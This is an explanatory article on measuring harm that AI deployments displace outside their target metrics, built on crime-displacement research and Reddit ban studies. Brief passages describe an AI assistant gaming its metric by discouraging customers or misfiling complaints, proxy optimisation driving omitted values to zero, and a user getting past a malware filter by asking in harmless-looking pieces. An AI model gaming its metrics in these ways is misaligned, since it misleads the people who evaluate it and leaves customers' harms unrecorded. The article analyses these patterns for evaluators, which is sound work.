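# Detecting harms that AI deployments push outside the metrics they were judged on

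## What displacement means, and why a single target invites it

From January 1971 every new car in England had to have a steering-column lock, and the share of new cars stolen fell to about a third of its earlier level. The risk of theft for older cars, which lacked the lock, almost doubled.

Criminologists call it displacement when an intervention prevents harm in one place, time or form but causes it to reappear in another. They have measured it for about fifty years, largely to answer critics who hold that crime prevention only moves crime elsewhere. The same doubt applies when an organisation judges an AI system it has deployed by one visible outcome, the target metric, such as the number of complaints it closes or the minutes it saves. That number can improve while harm grows in another channel, at a later date or among other people, just as the locks would have looked like a complete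 success to anyone who counted only new cars in 1972.

René Hesseling's *Displacement* (1994) reviewed 55 studies of the subject, including the car-lock study. Some of the researchers found the opposite of displacement, called diffusion of benefits, which is improvement outside the area an intervention targets. In Dover, cameras in only one of two adjacent car parks reduced car crime in both.

### Harm that moved, new harm, and changes in the record

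A side effect is new harm that an intervention creates, whereas displacement moves existing harm. After police stepped up surveillance at a Dutch shopping centre and the centre closed some passages at night, drug users became less of a nuisance by day and more of one after dark, and shoplifting and burglary appeared in nearby areas. These changes were displacement. The evaluators also suspected that the heavier police presence had made some of the drug users violent. If so, the violence was a side effect, since the project had not suppressed it anywhere else.

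Sometimes a metric improves because only the record has changed. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her geography students answers to the state's basic-skills tests to improve her own performance rating. Cheating like this changes the scores without shifting any harm to other students. An AI system that files complaints under "general enquiries" lowers its complaints count in the same way.

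Each of the three cases requires a different calculation of the net benefit. Suppose an intervention appears to prevent 100 incidents. If 50 of them have reappeared nearby, it has prevented only 50. If it also causes 20 injuries of a new kind, it has still prevented 50 incidents, but someone has to weigh the injuries against them. If all 100 incidents still happened but were not recorded, it has prevented none.

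Some displaced harms matter more than others. *Defining Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police, calls displacement benign when, for example, robbers turn to petty theft or crime spreads from a few repeat victims to many people. It calls displacement malign when offenders turn to more serious crimes or more vulnerable victims.

A rise in crime near an intervention may also be unrelated to it. When foot patrols began in St. Louis, burglary rose temporarily in 93 adjacent areas, which the evaluator attributed to new houses and shopping centres. Hesseling warns that researchers who see such a rise typically assume it is displacement, and so may overestimate how much displacement occurs.

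### The five forms

Thomas Reppetto listed five forms of displacement in the 1970s, and Andresen (2010), in the encyclopedia entry *Displacement*, still follows his list.

Spatial displacement is the familiar kind. On one public housing estate, a prevention project cut thefts from cars from 41 to 5, while at another location nearby they rose from 47 to 105. The rise of 58 exceeds the fall of 36, so displacement probably doesn't explain all the extra thefts. To tell how many would have happened anyway, evaluators would need a control area, a similar place that neither the project nor its spillovers reach. For an AI system, the "place" is often a channel. If a platform's filter removes abuse from public comments, the abusers may continue in private messages, where the filter does not run.

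In temporal displacement, the harm moves to another hour, day or year. Detroit once imposed a 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. curfew on juveniles, and the afternoon's share of all reported crime rose from 13% to 22%. A fall in night-time crime alone could raise that share, but total crime would have had to drop by about 40% to explain the whole increase.

Software offers an AI example. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. It used difference-in-differences, comparing the before-and-after change in these projects with the change in 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted Cursor. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic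 code checks rose 30% and code complexity rose 41%, and both increases lasted. The study also estimated that these accumulated problems slowed later work. The added complexity is, strictly speaking, a side effect, but the effort that developers save in the first month and have to spend later is temporal displacement. The early-2025 editors are now old, so the effects may not be the same size with current tools.

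The steering locks caused target displacement, since thieves kept stealing cars but switched to older ones. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) describes an AI counterpart. It tried four techniques for reducing one kind of stereotype at a time in ten open language models of at most seven billion parameters, then tested each model for stereotypes of gender, race, religion and profession. Reducing the targeted bias frequently made another one worse. The religion figures are less reliable because they rest on only 78 test items, against 976 for race. The case is also borderline between displacement and a side effect, because nothing in it corresponds to a thief who finds one car locked and moves on to the next. Chand and colleagues suspect that the biases share parts of the model's internal representation, so editing one disturbs the others.

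A tactical shift is a change of method in pursuit of the same goal. After 1,300 London post offices put up security screens, robberies fell from 266 in 1982 to 21 in 1985, but failed attempts increased as robbers began threatening cashiers through the screens with guns. Similarly, if a chatbot's filter blocks a user's request for malicious software, the user can ask for the program in five harmless-looking pieces.

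The last kind of displacement is a change of offence. A Dutch campaign cut theft from cars by 25% in its project area, but some offenders apparently switched to bicycle theft, shoplifting and pickpocketing. Similarly, if a bank's AI model blocks payments on stolen cards, criminals may instead talk customers into transferring the money themselves. That is a different crime and may well appear in another department's figures.

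The forms of displacement can combine. A burglar can change district, hour and method at once, and more than 40% of the evaluations in Hesseling's review looked at several forms together.

Some writers add a sixth form, in which a new offender takes the place of one who has stopped. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls this replacement, and reserves "displacement" for changes offenders make so they can keep offending. The distinction matters for the remedy. When police arrest a drug dealer and another takes over the corner, the newcomer is filling a vacancy in a market that was still there, so the arrest has not pushed the harm elsewhere. The same is true when a platform bans one spammer and another takes their place. The total amount of spam can't distinguish replacement from displacement, because it may be the same whether the old sender has opened a new account or a new sender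 has arrived.

### How often criminologists find it

The standard count is by Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*. They reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, meaning measures such as locks and lighting that make a crime harder, riskier or less rewarding. Many evaluators had looked for more than one form, or in more than one place, which gave 572 separate inspections. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* has the breakdown:

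| Form | Displacement found (cases) | Diffusion found (cases) | Share of all inspections (number) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 36% (11) | 16% (5) | 5% (31) |
| Target | 33% (26) | 24% (19) | 14% (80) |
| Offence type | 26% (36) | 16% (22) | 24% (140) |
| Spatial | 23% (62) | 37% (100) | 47% (272) |
| Tactical | 22% (11) | 12% (6) | 9% (49) |
| All | 26% (146) | 27% (152) | 100% (572) |

Displacement and diffusion are about equally common in the bottom row only because it includes the spatial row. In the other 300 inspections, the evaluators found displacement 28% of the time and diffusion 17%. People usually quote the bottom row as evidence that displacement is the exception and that benefits spread just as often, which is fair for crime that moves from place to place. But much of what an AI deployment might displace would go to another time, method or group of people, so 28% and 17%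 are probably the better starting point.

Evaluators looked for temporal displacement less often than any other form but found it at the highest rate, in 11 of 31 cases. That is thin evidence. Even if every inspection were independent, the true rate could lie anywhere from about 21% to 53%. Evaluators also probably look for temporal displacement mainly when they already have a reason to, as with a curfew. Hesseling reports that every study in which researchers expected temporal displacement observed it, compared with about half for the spatial and target forms. He explains that offenders prefer the change that takes the least effort, and waiting an hour is easier than learning a new kind of crime.

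Earlier reviews found that displacement is seldom total. John Eck reviewed 33 studies in 1993 and found little or no displacement in 91% of them and a substantial amount in three. Of the 55 studies Hesseling reviewed, 22 showed no displacement (six of these showed diffusion) and 33, or 60%, showed some, but none showed complete displacement. Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26% of cases, which is compatible with Hesseling's 60% because they counted inspections and he counted studies. A study that found displacement in one of five inspections would count as showing displacement in his review. Guerette and Bowers could compare spatial displacement with the gain in 13 evaluations, and the displacement tended to be smaller.

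All these figures are less certain than they appear. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1* explains that two reviewers read each evaluation and noted whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. Many evaluations had designs too weak for a confident answer, and a few reported findings without supporting data. The Center therefore offers the percentages as a general guide.

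Evaluators can miss displacement when offenders move to a jurisdiction whose records are unavailable or switch to crimes that victims rarely report. Even with perfect records, displaced crime can spread too thinly to notice. Andresen imagines nine neighbourhoods in a square. The middle one has ten crimes a month and the others average five. A project halves crime in the middle, but all five crimes move to neighbouring areas, one to each of five neighbourhoods. No one could detect this displacement, because a neighbourhood that averages five crimes will often have six. Pooling the eight neighbours into one catchment area, the untreated zone where evaluators look for displaced crime, does not help much. Their monthly total rises from 40 to 45, but chance alone typically changes it by about six. Andresen concludes that measured displacement probably understates the real amount.

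### Why one target moves harm

Harm can move without anyone intending it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer hires a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The burden on the worker depends on total effort, so more attention to one task makes attention to the others more burdensome. Up to a point, the worker is willing to work for a fixed wage and will divide the time however the employer likes. If the employer adds a bonus for the measured task, the worker shifts effort to it from the unmeasured tasks, which earn no bonus.

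Suppose a support clerk spends *m* hours a day closing tickets and *u* hours tracing the faults behind them, and the employer can count only the hours on tickets. Let the value of the work be 10√(*mu*), so that it is zero if the clerk neglects either task, and let the burden on the clerk be (*m* + *u* − 8)², which is lowest at eight hours. On a fixed wage the clerk works eight hours, the employer asks for four on each task, and the value is 40. If the employer adds a bonus of 4 for each hour on tickets, the clerk works until the added burden of one more hour equals the bonus, which happens when 2(*m* + *u* − 8) = 4. The clerk then works ten hours, all on tickets, because only those hours earn the bonus. The measured hours rise from 4 to 10, and the value of the work falls from 40 to zero.

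Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in cases of this kind the best bonus is zero, even for a worker who does not mind risk. The result assumes that the unmeasured task is indispensable and that effort shifts freely between tasks. If the unmeasured task is merely useful, a bonus can be worth the reduced effort on that task. If work on one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measured one raises effort on both, which is roughly what economists would call diffusion of benefits. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

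In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that AI developers routinely cannot write a complete objective, for much the same reasons that employers cannot write complete contracts. Some outcomes are too hard to specify or enforce, and nobody foresees others. The practical question is therefore how much damage an incomplete objective does.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system that never stops optimising. People in the model value several attributes of the world and want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The designer can include only some of these attributes in the proxy, the objective that the system maximises. If the system ever settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above that level, the system could lower it, spend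 the freed resources on something in the proxy and score higher, so it would not yet have settled.

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which this eventually drives true value below any given level, whichever attributes the designer chose and however the system optimises. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, which tends to be the case where returns diminish. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

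Their illustration is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement. With starting values that favour the other two, and no attribute below zero, the numbers run like this:

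| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The early gains are real, so evaluators who stopped a pilot midway would accurately report a success. The damage comes later, and in the last step the proxy rises by about 0.1 while total value falls by nearly 2.

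Few deployments meet all the model's assumptions. Optimisation eventually stops, managers change targets, and laws and contracts set minimum levels for some of what the metric omits. The model also assumes a fixed pool of resources, but an AI system that does the same work in less time enlarges that pool, so its gain need not come at the expense of anything else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regularly revising the proxy can keep true value rising, provided the system wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than people can react. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that the known cases of agents exploiting flawed rewards have typically been benign.

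A complete list of attributes does not remove the problem either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy includes a small reward for reaching an intermediate step toward the real goal, and the system that scores best stays at that step. The usual shorthand for this problem is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

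### Who moves the harm

Crime is displaced when offenders adapt, and adapting takes effort. Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright interviewed 128 imprisoned burglars. Of those who had ever been stopped by an obstacle, 43% said they burgled somewhere else, and 41% said they gave up, at least for a time. Offenders also tend to stay with the streets and methods they know. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing cites these limits as the main reason displacement so often doesn't happen.

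In an AI deployment, more parties can cause harm that the metric misses. For example, a company might judge its customer-service chatbot on the share of enquiries it closes without a human. The model may have learned in training that a discouraging answer ends a conversation as surely as a helpful one. Staff who share the target can leave the awkward cases until last. Customers who get nowhere may ring a branch, or post their account details on a public forum in the hope of a reply. Fraudsters may notice that the chatbot grants refunds more readily than the people it replaced.

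Criminologists' findings about burglars apply fairly well to the staff and the customers, who also have habits and limited patience. They apply less well to fraudsters who can automate the search for another way in. There is little reason to expect them to apply to the model at all, because training reinforces whatever behaviour raises the score over a great many attempts, and an unfamiliar route to a high score is no harder for the model to take than a familiar one.

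## Deciding where to look for moved harm

Before opening the results, an evaluator can guard against two mistakes by writing down where harm is likely to have moved and why. The first is mistaking chance variation for moved harm. Suppose an organisation tracks 20 figures besides its target metric, and each has a 5% chance of rising alarmingly in any quarter for reasons unconnected with its AI system. If the figures are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will do so, which means an evaluator who starts with the results will usually find something suspicious. The second mistake is missing harm that has moved somewhere none of the 20 figures covers.

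### What predicts the route

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing names three predictors of displacement: how motivated offenders are, how familiar they are with other places, targets and methods, and what opportunities are nearby.

Whether offenders move depends on their motivation. Career criminals will look for new opportunities, and people who steal to pay for drugs will look for another crime that brings in money. People who offended only because the chance was easy are more likely to stop. After street closures and intensive policing disrupted a street prostitution market in London, researchers found little evidence that the women had moved to other areas. Many had done the work only because it was easy money, and gave it up when it became harder and riskier.

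Determined offenders tend to move to places they know, usually near their homes, jobs, shops and friends. Displacement therefore becomes less likely with distance from the original place, a pattern criminologists call familiarity decay.

Displacement also depends on opportunity, because even a determined offender needs a suitable target within reach. The Center expects crime to move to the immediate surroundings especially when the treated place was a "crime attractor", a place offenders travelled to because they knew they would find opportunities there. A chatbot with a reputation for granting refunds attracts fraudsters in the same way. If its owner makes it stricter, those fraudsters are the most likely to try the phone line next.

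For an AI deployment, the predictors become three questions. Who still wants the result that the system now prevents? What other routes to it do they already know? Which of those routes is easiest to take from the point where the system stops them?

Habit does not limit what the model will do, so the evaluator can predict its behaviour by starting from the definition of the target metric and listing everything that would improve the number without improving the outcome. For a count of complaints, the list would include discouraging customers from complaining, filing complaints under another heading and ending conversations early.

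### An invented example: the bank's support assistant

Suppose a bank tunes the AI assistant in its app's support chat to reduce the number of complaints recorded there, and the number falls. Some of the drop may be a real improvement, because the assistant solves some problems before customers complain. The evaluator has to work out where the other missing complaints may have gone.

Take a customer whom a hotel has charged twice. She tells the assistant, which replies politely that the second charge is probably a temporary hold, and the chat ends without a complaint. If the assistant is wrong, there are at least four ways the problem can continue:

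| Route | Why it is plausible | Where to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Phone or branch | She still wants her money, knows the number and loses only the time it takes to wait | Complaints by phone and in branches |
| A later dispute | She believes the assistant, then finds both charges on her next statement | Card disputes and complaints to the ombudsman in the following months |
| Giving up | The sum is small, or she cannot face another queue | Surveys of people who used the chat; perhaps closed accounts |
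| Staff clean-up | The assistant has promised a refund or altered a record, and someone has to put it right | Reopened cases, manual corrections and staff hours |

The three questions help rank these routes. A customer missing £400 has more reason to persist than one missing £4, and most people already know how to phone their bank, so phone complaints about large sums are the first place to look.

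Giving up needs separate treatment because the comparison with crime doesn't hold here. A burglar who gives up stops doing harm, but a customer who gives up on a complaint has still lost the money, since the complaint only reports the harm. If the bank's customers have little motivation to complain, the least persistent may therefore have losses that no channel records.

The bank can find further routes from at least three sources. A process map, a diagram of every step from the first message to the closed case, will show each exit from the chat and who handles the case next. Front-line staff know about exits that the map leaves out. A phone agent may have noticed how many callers start by saying that the chat was no help, and a branch clerk may know which customers arrive with printouts. In old complaints, customers often describe what they had already tried. The bank can read complaints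 from before the launch without spoiling the evaluation, since they cannot contain its result.

Someone has to read them, though. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, tried to find messages about moving from Reddit to Voat, a similar discussion site with looser rules that has since closed. Judged against a human reader, only about 20% of the messages picked out by the strictest keyword search were about moving, and the search found only 13% of all the messages that were. A bank that searched its call notes for phrases like "tried the chat" might do no better.

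### Choosing a catchment area

Each route on the list needs a catchment area, where the evaluator counts harm before and after the launch. For the bank, the treated area is the chat channel, and phone complaints could be one catchment area. The control area might be the chat channel of a sister bank that serves other customers and has no assistant. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement*, a catchment area should be logically linked to the treated area, proportionate in size and free from contamination.

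There must be a logical reason to expect harm to move to the place being measured. If a council puts gates on alleys to stop burglars from entering houses at the back, it makes sense to count break-ins at the front, burglaries of businesses and robberies nearby. The reason also needs checking. After police in Newport News, Virginia, closed a street-corner marijuana market, some people claimed that the trade had moved to another drug market. But that market sold heroin, was much smaller, and had none of the former marijuana dealers.

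If the catchment area is too large, chance variation in its incident count hides moved harm. When incidents are independent, chance typically changes a count by about its square root. Suppose 50 incidents move into an area that normally has 100. The usual variation is about 10, so the rise is five times as large and hard to miss. If the area normally has 5,000 incidents, the usual variation is about 71, and a rise of 50 can't be distinguished from chance.

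By the same arithmetic, 50 moved incidents equal at least twice the chance variation only if the normal count is about 625 or lower, because the square root of 625 is 25. If the evaluator compares one count from before the launch with one from after, both vary by chance, and the limit drops to about 310. Real complaints also arrive in clusters, as when one failed payment run produces hundreds in a day, so the practical limit is lower.

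An area that is too small will miss harm just outside it. Suppose a small area with a normal count of 100 receives 20 of the 50 moved incidents, which is twice the chance variation in that count. Extending the area until its normal count is 400 might capture 45 of them, or 2.25 times the chance variation, a slight improvement. Catching the last five by extending it to a normal count of 5,000 would reduce the ratio to 0.7. The Center says that no size is right in general, and suggests trying a smaller and a larger area together.

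Digital records often allow a better solution. The bank can count only the phone complaints from customers who used the chat in the previous two weeks, which removes most of the unrelated complaints and keeps most of the moved ones. A police force can rarely do this, because it does not know who would have committed a burglary on the treated street.

The count should be **free from contamination**, meaning that nothing other than the deployment is changing it. If the bank redesigns its phone menu in the month the assistant launches, phone complaints may change for that reason. Two deployments can also share a catchment area. If the mortgage department launches its own assistant and its disappointed customers call the same number, either assistant could be causing a rise in phone complaints. Control areas can be contaminated too.

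### Rings, and a second park

Evaluators who have a map often draw rings around the treated area to see how far an effect reaches. One of the largest such evaluations covered the New Deal for Communities, a British government programme that spent about £2 billion over ten years in 39 deprived neighbourhoods in England. Part of the money paid for window locks, cameras, wardens and extra police.

McLennan and Whitworth (2008), in *Displacement of Crime or Diffusion of Benefit*, drew five rings around each neighbourhood, each 200 metres wide, reaching a kilometre from the boundary. They left out Islington and Hackney because the two adjoin and their rings would have overlapped, and Plymouth because they could find no suitable control areas. For the other 36, they compared yearly changes in violence, burglary, theft and criminal damage with changes in similar neighbourhoods under the same police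 force.

An intervention can displace only the crime it prevents, so McLennan and Whitworth tested the rings only where crime in the neighbourhood itself had fallen more than expected. That happened in 77 of 576 possible cases, which gave them 383 rings to test. They found signs of diffusion in 89 rings (23%) and of displacement in six (2%), and no clear change in the rest.

These figures are reassuring about displacement, but they are weaker evidence of diffusion than they seem. According to *Geographical displacement or diffusion of benefit around area-based interventions?*, a later article on the same data, a ring counted as showing diffusion if its result was beyond the 85th percentile for comparable areas. Chance alone could put around 57 of the 383 rings there. It should also have put about as many at the other extreme, where there were only six, so something was lowering crime in the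 rings. That may have been the programme, or local events that affected a neighbourhood and its surroundings together, such as a police operation covering both. The improvements seldom lasted, which fits the second explanation. For example, burglary fell in all five rings around the Tower Hamlets neighbourhood in only one year.

The rings also provide a test of familiarity decay, or at least of its counterpart for benefits. Diffusion appeared in 29 of the innermost rings but only 10 of the outermost. However, the outer rings contain more people, so their crime rates vary less by chance and are less likely to reach a fixed threshold. The article therefore repeats the count with thresholds that are stricter for the inner rings and looser for the outer ones:

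| Distance from the boundary | Rings with diffusion, same threshold | Mild adjustment for size | Strong adjustment for size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 m | 29 | 22 | 17 |
| 200–400 m | 24 | 21 | 18 |
| 400–600 m | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 600–800 m | 11 | 12 | 15 |
| 800–1,000 m | 10 | 15 | 15 |

The article concludes that the decay persists after the adjustment, but the last column shows hardly any decay, and nobody knows which adjustment is correct. An evaluator who ranks AI channels from near to far should check for the same problem, because the far channels are often the large ones.

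Four of the six signs of displacement concerned thefts around the Newcastle neighbourhood in a single year. All four were in the second to fifth rings, so McLennan and Whitworth would have missed them if they had drawn only the first ring.

Rings around the treated area do not help if harm moves to a place beyond them. People who cause trouble in a park may go to another park several blocks away and ignore the streets between, because they want a park. The Center recommends treating such a place as its own catchment area, alongside the zone around the treated area. The bank's equivalent is the ombudsman, which is far removed from the chat window but exists to deal with complaints that the bank has not resolved.

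### When there is no map

Most AI deployments have no geography, so something else has to stand in for distance. There are at least four candidates.

Shared users are the most direct link between two services. Services are close if the same people use both, however different they look. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a dataset of moderation decisions on online platforms, includes the 2018 ban of the Reddit community r/greatawakening. One part of the data covers what the affected users did afterwards on Reddit. Another covers those who moved to Voat, whom the researchers could recognise because many had kept their usernames. Following the users of the banned community therefore gives two places to look for moved harm, the rest of Reddit and Voat.

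Similarity of task matters when someone wants a particular result and does not care how they get it. After Sweden introduced new identification procedures against cheque fraud, evaluators looked for displacement to a range of other conceivable crimes and found none. When cash machines in New York and Los Angeles became harder to rob, there was no evidence of a shift to robbing banks, the obvious alternative. When an AI system refuses a request, the equivalent alternative is any other tool that produces much the same output.

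When nobody chooses to move the harm, the natural place to look is the next step in the workflow. If an assistant closes a case with half the details missing, whoever handles the case next has to fill them in. That person may never have heard of the assistant's target metric. Similarly, code that an AI agent writes quickly goes to a human reviewer, whose hours probably appear in a different budget.

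Finally, the evaluator can trace who loses money. In the bank example, the hotel has been paid twice, so somebody is short by the amount of the extra payment. If the bank does not refund the customer, she either bears the loss or recovers it through a dispute, in which case the hotel loses the extra payment and the bank has some administrative work to do. Tracing who could end up paying sometimes reveals a group that nobody had thought of.

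The four measures can give different results. For example, back-office staff are next to the chat in the workflow, but no customer would think of contacting them. A sensible list therefore includes the nearest destination on each measure and one or two remote ones.

### Two banned communities and where they went

Researchers can test for moved harm in online communities because they can count what happens at the destination. In November 2017 Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for self-described "involuntary celibates", many of whom posted hatred of women. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting. Both communities set up their own websites. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) compared the 120 days before each measure with the 120 days after it.

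They fitted a straight line to the daily figures before the measure and another to those after it, leaving out 15 days on either side because activity was erratic. The drop between the lines was large. It came to 55% of the earlier daily average of posts for The_Donald and 73% for Incels. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the measures reduced activity. But their lines also have slopes, and following them to the end of the period gives a different picture:

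| Fitted daily figure | Just before | Just after | 120 days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The_Donald, posts | 26,650 | 12,230 | 27,760 |
| The_Donald, active users | 7,590 | 2,820 | 4,940 |
| Incels, posts | 4,840 | 2,190 | 4,730 |
| Incels, active users | 960 | 180 | 290 |

By the end, both communities were posting about as much as just before the measure, with far fewer people. For The_Donald, this is true only if the last month is included, when the killing of George Floyd set off a burst of posting. The Incels had been growing before the ban and kept growing at about the same rate afterwards, so they lost a few months' growth and most of their members.

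The new sites were busier per person largely because the more motivated users moved and the casual members stayed behind. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched 8,651 usernames between r/The_Donald and its new site. These users had averaged 127 posts each on Reddit, against 37 for the community as a whole, and they typically posted less after the move than before.

The content of the posts also changed, but clearly only in The_Donald's community. Among posts that mentioned its favourite targets, such as "leftists", the share that a classifier rated as toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points, or 42% of its earlier average. The equivalent share for the Incels did not change significantly. The most hostile members might have been the most likely to move, so the researchers also compared the same people before and after the move. Among matched The_Donald users who had posted something toxic in both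 places, the toxic share of their posts rose by about 32%. These users therefore seem to have changed their behaviour when they moved, although 120 days is too short to show whether the change lasted.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed each community to only one destination, and they acknowledge that there were others. After the ban on r/Incels, for instance, another Reddit community, r/Braincels, became popular, and Reddit banned it in October 2019. In *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?*, Russo, Styzcen and colleagues (2025) measured activity after this second ban in r/exredpill, a forum for people trying to leave such movements. They used 48 Reddit communities with a similar membership to estimate what activity there would have been without the ban. Actual activity was 88% higher than the estimate. It was 65% higher than expected after Reddit banned a related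 community, r/MGTOW, in 2021.

The newcomers to the recovery forum do not seem to have come to heckle, since Russo and colleagues found no accompanying surge of abuse. Posting there does not prove that anyone has changed their mind, but the result is still a reason to list good destinations as well as bad ones. The bank's customers, for example, may be using its help pages more and solving problems there that they would once have complained about.

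Harm can also move into other people's communities. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues, 2025) covers six ordinary Voat forums, on subjects such as jokes, games and technology, through four waves of Reddit bans between 2015 and 2020. Their average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from about 0.12 in late 2015 to over 0.24 by mid-2018. In Voat's humour forum it rose from about 0.10 to over 0.25, while toxicity in Reddit's r/funny stayed flat.

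This was visible because Voat was small. The six matching forums on Reddit had 158 times as much activity, so a group of angry newcomers that would hardly be noticed in r/funny could transform its counterpart on Voat. Tomašević and colleagues rightly present their results as descriptive, because they could not tell which newcomers had come from banned communities, and the turning points in toxicity were scattered over several years instead of clustering around the bans. Voat's lax rules might have caused some of the increase independently of Reddit's bans.

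Where people went depended partly on how close-knit their community was. Loosely organised communities spread out into Voat's general forums, but followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory gathered mainly in forums of their own. An evaluator therefore needs a wide set of bystander communities when studying a loosely organised group, but for a close-knit one it makes more sense to look for a single new meeting place.

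The choice of measure can hide a migration even when monitoring covers the right place. Ahmed counted posts and comments in the Voat counterpart of r/FatPeopleHate, which Reddit banned in June 2015. The total rose from 180 in the 90 days before the ban to 46,750 in the 90 days starting on the date of the ban. The number that discussed moving from Reddit rose from about 7 to about 260, but their share fell from 3.8% to 0.6% because other posts and comments increased faster. The bank could make the same error if it monitored only the share of phone calls that mention the chat.

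Averages can also hide the worst cases. In 2020 Reddit banned about 2,000 communities at once. According to *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024), 15.6% of the affected users left the site and those who stayed became 4.1% less toxic on average, but about 5% of users became much more toxic. Evaluators may therefore need to count the worst cases in a catchment area as well as calculate the mean.

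### Does familiarity decay hold when switching is almost free?

Switching websites takes seconds, whereas a burglar who tries a new district has to travel there and learn its streets. The_Donald's moderators had made switching easier by pinning links to the new site at the top of the old forum, and members could reserve their Reddit usernames on the new site. The number of people posting each day still fell by more than half, which suggests that effort isn't all that keeps people from moving.

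These people stood to lose the company of other users. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that Reddit makes communities easy to find, an advantage that a separate website lacks. *Reddit Rehab* (2025), a paper about users who lost their preferred Reddit apps, describes a similar case among academics who left Twitter for Mastodon, a rival network, after Elon Musk bought it. Many came back because Mastodon was not a suitable substitute. Familiarity decay thus seems to hold online, with the loss of an audience taking the place of distance.

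That reason does not apply to someone who uses an AI model as a tool. A person who wants a piece of text or code needs no audience, and a second model may provide much the same thing through a nearly identical chat window. None of these studies covers people who switch between AI services, so the size of any decay there is unknown. It is safer to assume the decay is small and give distant alternatives as much attention as near ones. Bank customers are in between, because phoning takes them perhaps half an hour, which is enough to stop some of them.

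### Misuse that moves to another AI provider

An AI company that blocks a malicious user will see less misuse on its own service. All three predictors suggest that much of the blocked misuse could continue elsewhere. People who attack computer systems for money or for a government have a strong motive, need to learn little to use a different model, and can easily find alternatives.

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a November 2026 blog post by the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), described some of those alternatives. The agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC attributed the attackers' low costs largely to widely available hacking software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Anybody can download and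 run an open model. The resellers sell unauthorised access to someone else's models.

This is evidence that attackers use the other routes, but not that anyone's safeguards pushed them there. Some may have chosen an open model from the start because it was cheap. To establish displacement, an evaluator would need to show that particular users, or at least a recognisable kind of attack, disappeared from one service and then appeared in another.

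How feasible it is to detect moved harm depends on where the harm goes. If a blocked user opens a new account with the same company, the company can look for similar behaviour among recent sign-ups. If the user buys access from a reseller, the requests may still reach the company's own servers under another customer's name, where the company can search for them without outside help. A move to a competitor would be visible only if the two companies compared records. If the user switches to a downloaded model, there may be no provider's log, and the first trace may be a report from a victim.

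Victims' reports are an attractive place to look for moved harm because they cover every route. But national totals are so large that a company that blocks a few dozen attackers could not expect to detect their effect there, even if every one of them had carried on.

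## Calculating how much harm moved

Suppose the bank switches on its assistant in one region and leaves a similar region without it as a control area. It counts complaints over equal periods before and after the launch:

| Complaints | Symbol | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, region with the assistant (treated area) | R | 400 | 240 |
| Phone and branch, same region (catchment area) | D | 200 | 290 |
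| Chat, comparison region (control area) | C | 400 | 360 |
| Phone and branch, comparison region | K | 200 | 180 |

Anyone who looks only at the first row will conclude that the assistant cut complaints by 40%. In the formulas below, the subscript 0 marks the count before launch and 1 the count after, so R₀ is 400 and R₁ is 240.

### From the gross effect to the total net effect

Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson introduced the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention* (2003). The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* presents it with three related measures. The simplest is the gross effect, the fall in the treated area:

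GE = R₀ − R₁ = 400 − 240 = 160

The net effect allows for what would have happened anyway, by dividing each count by the control area's count for the same period:

NE = R₀/C₀ − R₁/C₁ = 400/400 − 240/360 = 0.33

Before the launch, the two regions had equal numbers of chat complaints, and afterwards the treated region had two for every three in the control region. The net effect is a difference between ratios, not a number of complaints.

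The WDQ compares the change in the catchment area with the change in the treated area:

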